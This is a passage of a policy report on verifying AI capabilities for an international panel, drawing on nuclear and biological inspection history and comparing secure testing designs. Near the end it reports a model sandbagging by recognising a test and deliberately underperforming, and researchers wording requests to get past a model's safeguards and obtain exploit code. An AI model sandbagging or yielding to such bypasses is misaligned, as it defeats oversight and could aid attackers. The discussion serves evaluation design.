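The largest attempt to use information barriers was the Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the IAEA began in 1996. Its aim was to let the IAEA check plutonium and uranium from dismantled weapons while the material was still in secret shapes. In related work in August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos demonstrated a prototype to Russian visitors.

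The three parties declared the initiative a success in 2002 and never used it. Kelley says Russia and the United States might have tolerated some loopholes between themselves, but they considered it too risky to expose weapon secrets to inspectors from countries without nuclear weapons. Thomas Shea, who managed the project at the IAEA, was more positive and proposed it as a possible model in *The Trilateral Initiative* (2008). They may both be right, because equipment can work and still not convince the people whose secrets it is meant to protect.

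Britain and Norway began working on the same problem in 2007. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played a country with nuclear weapons and Britain one without, so no real weapon secrets were at risk. The mock bomb held radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. The two countries also developed an information barrier together, so that each could watch the other's design choices. The project showed that a country without nuclear weapons can help verify disarmament, but neither country was trying to cheat.

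In 2014 Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that avoids most of the electronics. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* uses an idea from cryptography, where one person can prove a statement to another without revealing why it is true.

The method compares a warhead with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The host shoots neutrons through each object at a row of simple detectors that record hits as bubbles in a gel. The host secretly preloads each detector with enough bubbles that a genuine warhead would bring the total to about 1,000. If a genuine warhead lets an average of 300 neutrons through to a particular detector, the host preloads that detector with about 700 bubbles. After a genuine warhead is tested, every detector holds about 1,000, so the inspectors can look at all of them and learn nothing about the warhead's shape.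 If the object is a fake that lets 500 neutrons through to that same detector, the detector ends up with about 1,200.

Random variation in the totals could still reveal information about the object. Neutron counts vary by roughly the square root of their average, so a count of 300 typically varies by about 17. If the host always loaded exactly 700 bubbles, the total would also vary by about 17, and inspectors could infer the count of 300 by repeating the test enough times. The host must therefore load a random number of bubbles that averages 700. The total then varies by about 32, the square root of 1,000, whatever the object is.

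The host could try to cheat by loading one set of detectors to match the fake. To prevent this, the inspectors choose at random which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the other object. A cheating host has a 50% chance of going undetected once and about a 3% chance of going undetected five times in a row. The inspectors still need to confirm that the reference warhead is genuine, perhaps by choosing it from a deployed missile.

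The 2014 paper relied on computer simulations. Two years later, Glaser, Goldston and colleagues tried the method in a laboratory, with metal cubes in place of warheads. No country has used it on a real weapon.

### Each side opens as much as it sees

Reciprocity gives each side a reason to keep its inspection demands modest, although it doesn't itself hide anything. In 1987, while negotiating a treaty to ban medium-range missiles, the United States asked for the right to inspect almost any Soviet site. When the Soviet Union began to accept the idea, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same right in the United States, and backed away from the proposal.

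The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union each station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for up to 13 years. Americans watched the gates of a factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Magna, Utah.

New START, a 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, gave the United States and Russia 18 inspections each per year. To check how many warheads a missile carried, inspectors chose the missile and counted its warheads after the host had covered each one. They could see how many objects there were, but not what the objects looked like.

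Reciprocity can also help states trust each other's equipment. The Open Skies Treaty let members fly over each other's territory, and the other members could examine an aircraft and its cameras before it flew. Representatives of the observed country travelled on board, and both sides received the same pictures.

Reciprocity gives a government an excuse to stop inspections when access becomes unequal. Russia withdrew its sites from New START inspections in August 2022, arguing that Western sanctions prevented its own inspectors from travelling to the United States. Inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and did not resume before the treaty expired in February 2026. Reciprocity also requires both sides to have something comparable to show, but most countries on the UN's AI panel have no frontier model.

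### The American rejection of 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations. On 25 July 2001 Donald Mahley, the American negotiator, told them the United States would not accept the draft, even if they changed the text. He said the draft "would put national security and confidential business information at risk".

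The argument against routine inspections is stronger for biology than for chemistry. A drug company's most valuable secret may be a strain of microbe, and someone who takes a few living cells can grow more. Visits to biodefence laboratories might also show an enemy which germs the country couldn't yet protect against. The American drug industry opposed routine visits.

Mahley also argued that the protocol wouldn't catch cheats. Legitimate vaccine production uses much of the same equipment as weapons work, and a small laboratory can remove evidence quickly. This is consistent with his fear of losing secrets, because visits could expose the secrets of an honest country with many advanced laboratories but fail to detect cheating by a dishonest one.

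Supporters of the protocol, including the European Union and several arms-control specialists in Britain and the United States, replied that the draft already had managed access and confidentiality rules like those in the chemical treaty, which the American chemical industry had supported. In the most routine visits, the host would even have decided how much the visitors could see. The supporters also complained that the United States had helped weaken the draft during the negotiations and then rejected it partly for being weak.

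The supporters had the better argument on secrecy. A host that controls what visitors see can protect a microbial strain by keeping it in a locked freezer. But this strengthens Mahley's other objection, because a cheat could hide a strain the same way. Six weeks after his speech, the New York Times revealed secret American biodefence projects, including a small germ factory that the government had built in Nevada to see how easily others could build one. The supporters suspected that the United States had been protecting work like this all along. More than two decades later, the convention still had no inspectors.

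### What needed a treaty

| Device | What it rested on | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing inspectors | Treaties and the agreements under them | Regular |
| Limits by nationality | An arrangement with the host in South Africa and Libya, and a Security Council decision for Iraq's declaration | A few special cases |
| Managed access | Treaties, with national laws adding further limits | Regular, but never in a challenge inspection |
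| Blinded chemical analysis | A procedure under a treaty | Real inspections |
| Information barriers and zero-knowledge tests for warheads | Research projects | Trials only |
| Reciprocity | Treaties | Decades of inspections, mostly between Washington and Moscow |

The methods that needed only a procedure were quick to set up. The Security Council took a weekend to decide who could read Iraq's declaration, while the chemical weapons treaty took more than a decade to negotiate. But procedures depend heavily on the host's reasons for cooperating. South Africa and Libya wanted other countries to believe they had given up their weapons, so they let inspectors into places that no treaty obliged them to open. Kelley writes that Libya quickly stopped cooperating once the United States and Britain were satisfied and the sanctions ended.

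## Can a panel test a model without carrying its secrets away?

No treaty obliges AI developers to admit international inspectors, so a panel that wanted deep access soon would have to agree on a procedure with each developer. How well a procedure protects secrets depends on what the panel wants to know. One of the hardest questions it could ask is whether an unreleased model gives novices substantial help with a dangerous biological task.

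### What the panel would have to measure

The best test of whether a model helps people with a dangerous task would be a trial comparing people who have the model with people who don't. Asking the model a few alarming questions wouldn't be enough, because it wouldn't show how well people do without the model. Researchers would recruit volunteers with no laboratory training and give half of them the internet, and the other half the internet and the model. Everyone would then attempt the same harmless task, chosen because it needs similar skills to the dangerous one.

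Suppose the panel decides in advance that a gain of 10 percentage points counts as substantial, then finds that 20% of people succeed with the internet alone and 35% succeed with the model as well. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error on that 15-point gain is about 12 points. The true gain could be anywhere from 3 to 27 points, so the panel couldn't tell whether it was substantial. It would need about 600 people in each group to raise the lower end of the range to 10.

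Such a trial would be slow and expensive, and would expose an unreleased model to 600 strangers, 15 times the membership of the UN panel. A panel would therefore probably start with a written test run and marked by a computer. The test would measure only the model's knowledge, and a novice might fail to follow good advice. But if the model scores badly and the score reflects its real ability, the panel can probably skip the trial.

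The written test could go like this:

1. The panel agrees on a pass mark and on three possible answers: the model scores above it, the model scores below it, or the test can't tell. Suppose the pass mark is 60%, the score of trained biologists who can use the internet.
2. Three biologists appointed by the panel write 200 questions and a marking guide. The other members don't see them.
3. The developer supplies two versions of the model, one with its usual safeguards and one that it has trained not to refuse. Without the second version, the test might mostly measure refusals.
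4. A computer puts every question to each version ten times, which produces 4,000 answers.
5. A log records who connected, when, and which files they opened.
6. A program marks the answers, and one of the biologists checks a sample by hand.
7. The developer can correct factual errors in the draft result but has no say in the conclusion.
8. All 40 members receive one of the three agreed answers for each version.

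This leaves open who controls the computer and who can read the questions and answers.

### A supervised room at the developer's office

The simplest arrangement is for the three biologists to visit the developer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists precautions that other industries use with outside auditors, such as background screening, escorts, a room for reading documents, and a ban on wireless connections for visitors' devices. The biologists could leave their phones at the door, run the test on the developer's computer, and let the developer's staff check their notes on the way out.

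The weights would be fairly safe, because they would stay on the developer's machines and the visitors couldn't copy files. A room also suits open-ended research better than the other designs. If the model scored suspiciously low, the visitors could ask to fine-tune it the same day, or study its activations without exporting them. If the cause was still unclear, the developer could show them the relevant training records.

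A secure room protects algorithmic secrets badly, because a search at the door can't find what people remember. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest showing some material to only part of an audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Fewer people could then leak it, and vetting three people is much easier than vetting 40.

The panel also needs to keep its test questions secret. The test would run on the developer's computer, so the developer's staff could read the questions and later train a model on them. The panel would then have to write new questions for the next visit, and it couldn't fairly compare the new scores with the old ones.

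Visits also take up a developer's time shortly before a release. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is enough for the written test, but it leaves little time to work out why a score looks wrong and is too short for a trial with 1,200 volunteers.

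### Remote queries with a quota and a log

The biologists could instead stay at home and send their questions over the internet. Many of the controls that Hurel and colleagues propose for outside testers suit this design. Each tester would log in with a hardware security key to an account that worked only for the agreed task and expired automatically. The contract would forbid testers to store answers in a way that would help someone distill the model, and require them to delete their data afterwards. Someone would also check for forgotten accounts.

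Least privilege means giving testers only the access they need for a task, which here can be set as a number of tokens. The test takes 4,000 exchanges, or 4 million tokens at 1,000 tokens per answer. That is less than 3% of the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February 2026. A quota sized for one request therefore protects against distillation much better than a generous daily allowance.

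Hurel and colleagues assign nearly all the technical controls to developers, and most of the procedural and contractual ones to developers and testers jointly. Testers would have to store transcripts securely, train their staff and report breaches promptly. A testing company can do this, but the UN panel would struggle to because it has a small secretariat and members in 37 countries.

Remote access protects weights and algorithmic secrets well as long as the testers receive only text, but it protects hazardous findings less well. The version of the model without safeguards would send its answers to three laptops in three countries, and a foreign intelligence service would need to hack only one of them. The panel could reduce this risk by asking about the harmless stand-in task, but then it would have to assume that the model was equally good at the dangerous one.

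Logging is a harder problem because the developer wants to read every query to spot distillation, while the panel wants to keep its questions secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that testers' privacy is as important as developers' security and is often overlooked. Without that privacy, outsiders can't easily trust a tester's independence or results. Developers sometimes promise to keep no logs, but the panel can't verify this. Logging accounts, times and volumes but not the text would be a reasonable compromise, though it would miss a dishonest tester who used the quota to collect useful training data.

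The design also makes it hard to find out why a model behaves as it does. Charnock and colleagues say that a developer's interface could offer some grey-box and white-box tools without giving testers the model's parameters. They also warn that limits on query rates can leave testers with too few answers for reliable statistics, so the limits have to allow as many queries as the test needs.

Remote access is the most practical choice for the trial with novices because volunteers could use the model at supervised test centres. If 600 volunteers each had 50 exchanges with the model, they would produce 30,000 exchanges, a fifth of DeepSeek's alleged total, but each volunteer would hold only their own 50.

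### A national institute in the middle

In the third design, the biologists give their questions to a national institute, whose staff run the test and return one of the agreed answers. This works somewhat like a warhead information barrier, but with people instead of electronics.

The institutes already have the staff and the contacts. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK's institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation worked with its British counterpart to find security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and both companies made improvements as a result, according to NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses the center. These arrangements depend on the companies' consent, and the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with the two companies as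 voluntary.

Since the panel's members would never see the model or its answers, all three kinds of secret would be well protected from them. The institute's staff would see a lot, so the developer would have to trust one government instead of people of 37 nationalities. This leaves open whether other states would trust that government's answer.

The panel couldn't follow up on a surprising result. Suppose the model scores 64%, just above the pass mark. With 200 questions, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the correct answer is "can't tell". The institute's staff might notice that the model failed every question about one step and did very well on the rest. But if the agreement allows only three answers, they can't report this. The panel would have to negotiate another request, possibly after the model's release.

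The panel could at least check the institute's work by asking it to put the same questions to a model whose weights anyone can download. The panel could then run the same test on that model itself and compare the scores. A large difference would suggest a mistake or manipulation. Matching scores wouldn't prove that the institute had been honest about the secret model, because its staff would know which model was which.

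### How an enclave can test a hidden model

A secure enclave could replace the institute. Phones already use small ones to protect fingerprints and encryption keys. Larger ones in data centres can hold both a model and a set of questions without revealing either to the computer's operator.

The developer and the panel still have to know that they are sending their secrets to a real enclave running the right program. They can check this from a distance through **remote attestation**. For the biology test, the process would go as follows:

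1. The panel and the developer review the test program and agree on it. They each calculate its hash, the kind of digital fingerprint that inspectors used on Iraqi hard drives.
2. The enclave starts, and a secure chip calculates the hashes of the software it has loaded, from the basic firmware up to the test program.
3. The enclave creates two matching keys. Anyone can use the public one to lock a file, but only the private one can open it, and the private key never leaves the enclave.
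4. The chip signs the hashes and the public key with another secret key, which is built into the hardware and which nobody can extract.
5. The panel and the developer check the signature against the manufacturer's public records, and compare the hashes with their own. If someone has changed the program, the hashes won't match and both sides can stop.
6. The developer locks the weights with the enclave's key, and the biologists lock their questions and marking guide. Both send the locked files to the enclave.
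7. The enclave unlocks the files, runs the test, and issues a signed statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the program and the questions.
8. The enclave shuts down and erases what it held.

The agreement on the program matters most, because the program can see the weights, and a malicious one could copy part of them into its output. The developer should therefore read the code and insist on a very small output. If the program reports only how many of 200 questions a version of the model gets right, there are 201 possible scores, which fit into a single byte, so even a malicious program could steal almost nothing with each score.

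### Three trials

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for this purpose, ran a pilot in 2024 with staff from the UK's institute and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how the two sides prepared the test using fake versions of the model and the data. Both reviewed and signed the code, and a shared log recorded their actions. The test then ran in an enclave on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, in Microsoft's cloud.

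Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The procedure worked, but nothing in it was secret. GPT-2, a public model from 2019, stood in for an Anthropic model, and the questions came from five rows of a public biology dataset. The largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, and a model with 1.05 trillion would be about 700 times as large. The researcher running the test could also see the model's architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

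In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at the University of Cambridge tested a larger model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They had to compress it to 4 bits per parameter because their Amazon enclaves ran on ordinary processors with limited memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three public tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic language.

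The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip outside an enclave. The biology test's 4 million tokens would take 25 days and cost about $230 on one enclave, compared with five and a half hours and $5 on the graphics chip. The cost is no obstacle for a model of this size, but 25 days is a long time to ask a developer to delay a release.

Most of the delay came from using ordinary processors. Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave on suitable graphics chips to cost perhaps five times as much as normal computing. Trask and colleagues cite a slowdown of less than 5% for the chip, excluding the rest of the system.

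The most important trial so far came in 2026. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind let two outside groups test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in enclaves on Google's cloud. AVERI, an American institute that promotes AI auditing, used unpublished prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that makes AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts. The testers couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the responses.

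This was an advance because both sides had secrets to protect. It also included a government institute from outside the developer's country. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says the method could be especially useful for cybersecurity tests and for government bodies. Neither announcement gives the scores, the running time or the model's size.

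Calling the model "frontier class" is generous, though. Flash-Lite is the cheapest tier of the Gemini family, and Google had released version 2.5 to the public a year earlier. A thief would have gained much less from its weights than from those of a new flagship model.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also begun working with OpenMined to run evaluations with the same software, and plans to use what it learns to help develop voluntary standards.

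### How far this is from a frontier model

An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 1.05 terabytes of weights in the earlier example would need 14 of them. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues wrote that enclave protection didn't yet extend across several graphics chips. Newer chips are designed to remove that limit, but Trask and colleagues warn that large clusters create another risk, because the timing of messages between chips can reveal information about the model.

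A 2026 presentation on the conference site of USENIX, a computing association, shows that everyday use of enclaves is still modest. Google's production work in enclaves ran only on ordinary processors, using a model with 4 billion parameters, and models above 20 billion were a significant challenge. That work analysed how people use AI rather than testing models, but the memory limits are similar.

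Developers also use many kinds of chip. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes protecting a model on specialised AI chips either by using chips with built-in protection or by connecting the chips to an enclave on an ordinary processor. The newsletter writer elsiejang1 says in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Google's own AI chips don't yet have built-in protection, which may be why the Gemini trial ran on graphics chips.

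### Whose hardware?

An enclave moves the need for trust to the companies that make the hardware. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, describes a similar system that relies on Nvidia and AMD. The group acknowledges this reliance with the phrase "in Jensen and Lisa We Trust", referring to the two companies' chief executives. The group's demonstration also relied on Microsoft, whose cloud ran closed code that outsiders couldn't inspect.

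That may be good enough for an American testing company, but it's a serious problem for a panel with Chinese and Russian members, because Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all American. A Chinese developer could reasonably fear that the US government could get into an enclave they had made. American developers would worry just as much about an enclave made in China.

A panel could guard against a broken enclave by running the same test on enclaves from two manufacturers. Suppose each has an independent 2% chance of being secretly broken. A false score would go unnoticed only if both were broken, a chance of 0.04%. But the weights would be in two places, so the chance that a broken enclave exposed them would rise from 2% to almost 4%. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. Using two enclaves suits a panel that cares mostly about the score better than a developer mainly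 concerned with protecting the weights.

The enclave's location also matters. Researchers have broken enclaves before, sometimes with physical access to the computer, and intelligence services are among the attackers best equipped to do so. If the developer hosts the enclave, the weights, which it couldn't take back once leaked, never leave its building. Breaking in would then mainly expose the panel's questions, which the panel can replace.

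### What zero-knowledge proofs add

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust the chip. The developer would first publish a hash of the weights, which would commit it to one model without revealing the weights. The panel would then send its questions, and the developer would run the test and return the score with a mathematical proof that the committed model had produced it. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights, and the developer could not fake it without breaking the cryptography.

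But the proof hides the weights only from the people who check it. Whoever creates the proof normally needs both the weights and the questions, so the developer would see the panel's test. The developer couldn't retrain the model for that test, because it would already have committed to the weights, but the panel couldn't reuse the questions.

The main obstacle is computing power. Schnabl and colleagues describe these methods as "orders of magnitude slower" than enclaves, and *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) calls them prohibitive. If a proof took a thousand times as long as the ordinary computation, running the biology test on an 8-billion-parameter model would take more than seven months with the graphics chip used in the Cambridge trial. Zero-knowledge proofs may be useful for small parts of a test, but a panel couldn't use them to test a frontier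 model today.

### What each design protects

| Design | Model weights | Algorithmic secrets | Hazardous capability findings | Questions it handles badly or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised room | Strong, if visitors can't copy files | Weak, because visitors remember what they see | Moderate, because a few people read the answers | Whether novices succeed, and whether scores can be compared over time |
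| Remote queries | Strong with a small quota | Fairly strong for text alone | Weak, because answers reach the testers' computers | Why the model behaves as it does |
| National institute | Strong against panel members, but not against the institute's government | The same | The same | Anything the panel didn't ask in advance |
| Secure enclave | Strong, if the hardware is sound | Fairly strong, though the test's author may see the architecture | Strong, if only the score comes out | Whether novices succeed, and anything that requires a person to read the answers |
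| Zero-knowledge proof | Strong, whatever the hardware | Fairly strong | Strong for the answers, but the developer sees the questions | The same as for an enclave, and at present any test of a large model |

For the biology request, the panel could start with the written test, using an enclave if the model fits in one and a national institute otherwise. If the score is clearly low, the panel might not need further tests. If the score is high, it could ask for the trial with novices, and if the score is strange, it could send two or three people to a supervised room.

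The enclave is rated "strong" for hazardous findings, but if only the score comes out, no biologist can check the marking by hand, and a marking program might accept a confident answer that wouldn't work in a laboratory. The panel could release a small sample of answers to one biologist, but those answers would then need the same protection as in a supervised room. The biologist would also need permission to tell the developer about anything dangerous, because a developer that can't see the answers has no other way to learn what to fix. Hurel and colleagues want testers to report such discoveries to the developer within a fixed number of hours.

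### Did the developer supply the right model?

A developer can easily game a test that reports only a narrow answer. It could submit a weaker model than the one it plans to release, or test ten slightly different versions and publish only the lowest score. None of the designs prevents either tactic through secrecy alone.

The best reply is to check that the tested model is the one people later use. In Schnabl and colleagues' system, the enclave's signed statement contains the hash of the tested model and goes into a public log. When a customer later uses the model, another enclave calculates the hash of the weights it has loaded and stops if the two hashes differ. The customer receives a signed statement with each answer. A developer could still release a different model but couldn't pass it off as the tested one.

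For this to work, the released model must also run in enclaves, for every customer who wants to check it and on every kind of chip the developer uses. Staff in a supervised room or at a national institute could record the hash of the file they tested, but they couldn't see which file the public service was running. As a rougher check, they could save the tested model's answers to some harmless prompts and compare them with the public product's answers to the same prompts after release. This would probably reveal a very different model but might miss a small change.

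Even a perfect match covers only the exact version tested, because any compression or update changes the hash, and developers often compress models to save money. Schnabl and colleagues let an enclave certify that one model is a compressed copy of another, but the copy may perform worse. In their trial, the compressed model answered 51.4% of the general-knowledge questions correctly and the full one 58.9%, although other differences in the set-up contributed to the gap. A gap that large could lower a score on the biology test from 64% to 56.5%, below the pass mark. A panel looking for danger should therefore test the most capable version, even if a smaller one fits the enclave more easily.

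A hash also can't show whether the model performed as well as it could. If the model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms, its score can be misleading even when the tested and released models are identical. Fine-tuning can help reveal hidden ability, and Schnabl and colleagues say their design could include it as a step inside the enclave. The panel would have to request that step before the test, when it had not yet seen a score that might raise suspicion.

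Finally, Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its model, the surrounding software or its settings. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. They also propose four levels of assurance for audits. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company at the highest level, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. The lead author works for AVERI, which would benefit if more companies paid for audits, so he has little reason to understate what auditors can do.

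## What access do governments permit now?

A government could forbid a test even if the developer and the panel agree on every detail. In 2026 the United States twice restricted foreign access to new American models, by legal order in June and by request in September. It dropped each restriction within a few weeks.

### The June order

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, particularly against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defending computer systems. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, sent a letter ordering the company to suspend access to both "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered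 Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter.

Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, called the order the first export control to target specific AI models. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration had issued a broader rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025. The June order covered more than weights. It stopped a user in London, for example, from sending Fable a question, even though the user would have received only text in reply.

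Export controls usually apply to things that leave the country, but American law also covers **deemed exports**. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country. Showing someone a document or answering a question can be enough. For example, if an engineer in San Francisco explains a controlled manufacturing method to a French visitor, the engineer's employer may need a licence. The rule normally treats permanent residents like citizens, although the wording that RUSI quotes from Lutnick's letter makes no exception for them. Published information is exempt, so the rule doesn't affect a panel that reads only public research.

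A legal note in The National Law Review warned companies that indirect use of Fable could also count as a deemed export. A foreign employee might receive one just by using the firm's sales software, if that software sent requests to Fable in the background.

Anthropic cut off access for everyone, including Americans. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address shows a customer's approximate location but not their nationality.

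Lutnick's letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had worded requests in a way that got Fable to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could do everything in the report. If so, the order denied foreigners an ability that a Chinese model already had. Anthropic ran the tests itself and wanted its product back on sale, but it also reports that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

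The order applied only to foreigners, even though a way around a model's safeguards works equally well for Americans. The most likely explanation is that export law was the quickest tool the government had. Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process set by statute, which the order did not follow.

On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public the next day. The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised US officials earlier access to its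 most capable future models and their safeguards, and staff and computing power to help test them.

Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to meet the government's concern about foreign nationals in particular. Foreign customers ended up with roughly the access they had at the start, while the US government gained a promise of deeper access than before.

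### What such an order would do to a panel

The United States counts nearly all of the UN panel's 40 members as foreign nationals, including its Canadian co-chair, Yoshua Bengio. The June order would apply based on citizenship rather than residence, so it would cover Iran's member even though she works in Pittsburgh.

A developer could apply the order to a panel much more easily than to the public. Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of hundreds of millions of users, but it could check that of 40 panel members. A developer could therefore keep the American members connected and cut off the rest. The panel would then resemble the Security Council in 2002, when ten members had to judge Iraq's weapons declaration from an edited copy.

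Because the order was a licence requirement, the Commerce Department could in principle have made exceptions for named people. That would have given one government a veto over which panel members saw the evidence. Countries that admit nuclear inspectors have a similar veto, but the inspection agency can complain to a governing board if a country abuses it, while a panel would have nowhere to complain.

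The designs for testing a hidden model would have fared differently under the order:

| Design | Would foreign panel members have been able to use it? |
|---|---|
| Supervised room at the developer's office | No, even if the office was in California |
| Remote queries | No |
| The American institute runs the test and returns an agreed answer | Probably, if only American staff used the model |
| The British institute runs the test | No |
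| Secure enclave that returns only a score | Unclear, because the members' questions would still reach the model |

These are inferences from the order's wording and the legal note's interpretation of indirect use. Nobody tested them, because Anthropic switched the models off.

### Britain loses its early access and gets it back

The UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the June release. But when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it left the institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation. UK officials told the Financial Times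 that the decision pointed to a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the British institute until American authorities had tested them. Its sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior US official told Politico the reason was that "they're American companies", and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had answered ITPro's questions by the time ITPro published its story.

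The request was consistent with an executive order of 2 June. According to RUSI, the order offers the US government a voluntary preview of certain models before any other trusted partner sees them. The threshold for qualifying is classified, so a foreign institute can't tell in advance whether it will have to wait.

If American officials test a model first, others may still be able to test it before release. The British institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, possibly after the Americans had finished. But testing periods are short. The institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and if American officials had taken the first five days, it would have had at most a day or two left.

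On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, announced that Britain would keep its early access. He partly credited a recent summit with King Charles III that had brought together ministers and technology executives.

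Narayan said he was very confident that Britain could test the latest generation of models. But when Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country using someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (via NDTV Profit). He was right to be cautious, because Britain lost its place over a request that needed no change in the law, even though it is one of America's closest intelligence partners and its institute is the best-funded of its kind. An international panel would have no minister or king to lobby for it.

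### What these restrictions have to do with spying

Neither episode shows that American officials feared theft by foreign testers. The June order followed the discovery of a way around Fable's safeguards, so officials were apparently worried about misuse of the model rather than theft. In September, the official who spoke to Politico argued that America should come first. The British institute's staff had worked with the developers for years, and nobody publicly accused them of leaking anything.

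Officials may have had other, undisclosed reasons, especially for Mythos 5.1, where there is no public explanation. On the public record, though, better security would not have preserved foreign access in either case. A panel with perfect security would still have had foreign members in June, and in September it would still have had to wait behind the Americans.

The European Union's AI Act allows the EU's AI Office to demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them, either itself or through independent experts. RUSI contrasts this published legal basis with the classified threshold in the American executive order. But European officials are foreign nationals too, so if Washington issued another order like the one in June, an American developer could face a European demand for access and an American ban on granting it. The developer might then have to break one of the two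 laws or withdraw the model from Europe.

### China's limits and the two positions on the UN panel

China is moving in the same direction, since the export ban it proposed in October could cover its best models. Under a ban, a panel would need no one's permission to keep studying Chinese models that people have already downloaded, but it would lose access to the newest ones. If both governments restrict their best models, a panel may be free to test only models that were impressive a year ago.

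The United States and China disagree about the UN panel. In February 2026, the United States voted against appointing the panel's members. China did not, and its July 2025 action plan on global AI governance supported setting up a scientific panel under the UN.

The American position hardly softened during the year. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November, President Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's preferred name for AI.) Yet he also said that he and President Xi Jinping both want regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He may see no conflict between the two statements if he has national regulations in mind.

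Neither the US nor China has a known policy on giving the panel deep access. China gives up little by supporting a panel that reads only published research, and its support would mean more if a Chinese developer offered the panel an unreleased model. In February, the American delegate objected to UN involvement, not to the risk of leaks. Still, the US government seems very unlikely to grant export licences to a panel whose members it voted against.

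### Direct talks between Washington and Beijing

The Trump administration has been more willing to deal with China directly. The two countries held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of a round of trade talks, China's Ministry of Commerce said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue, so it began among economic officials rather than the people who test models.

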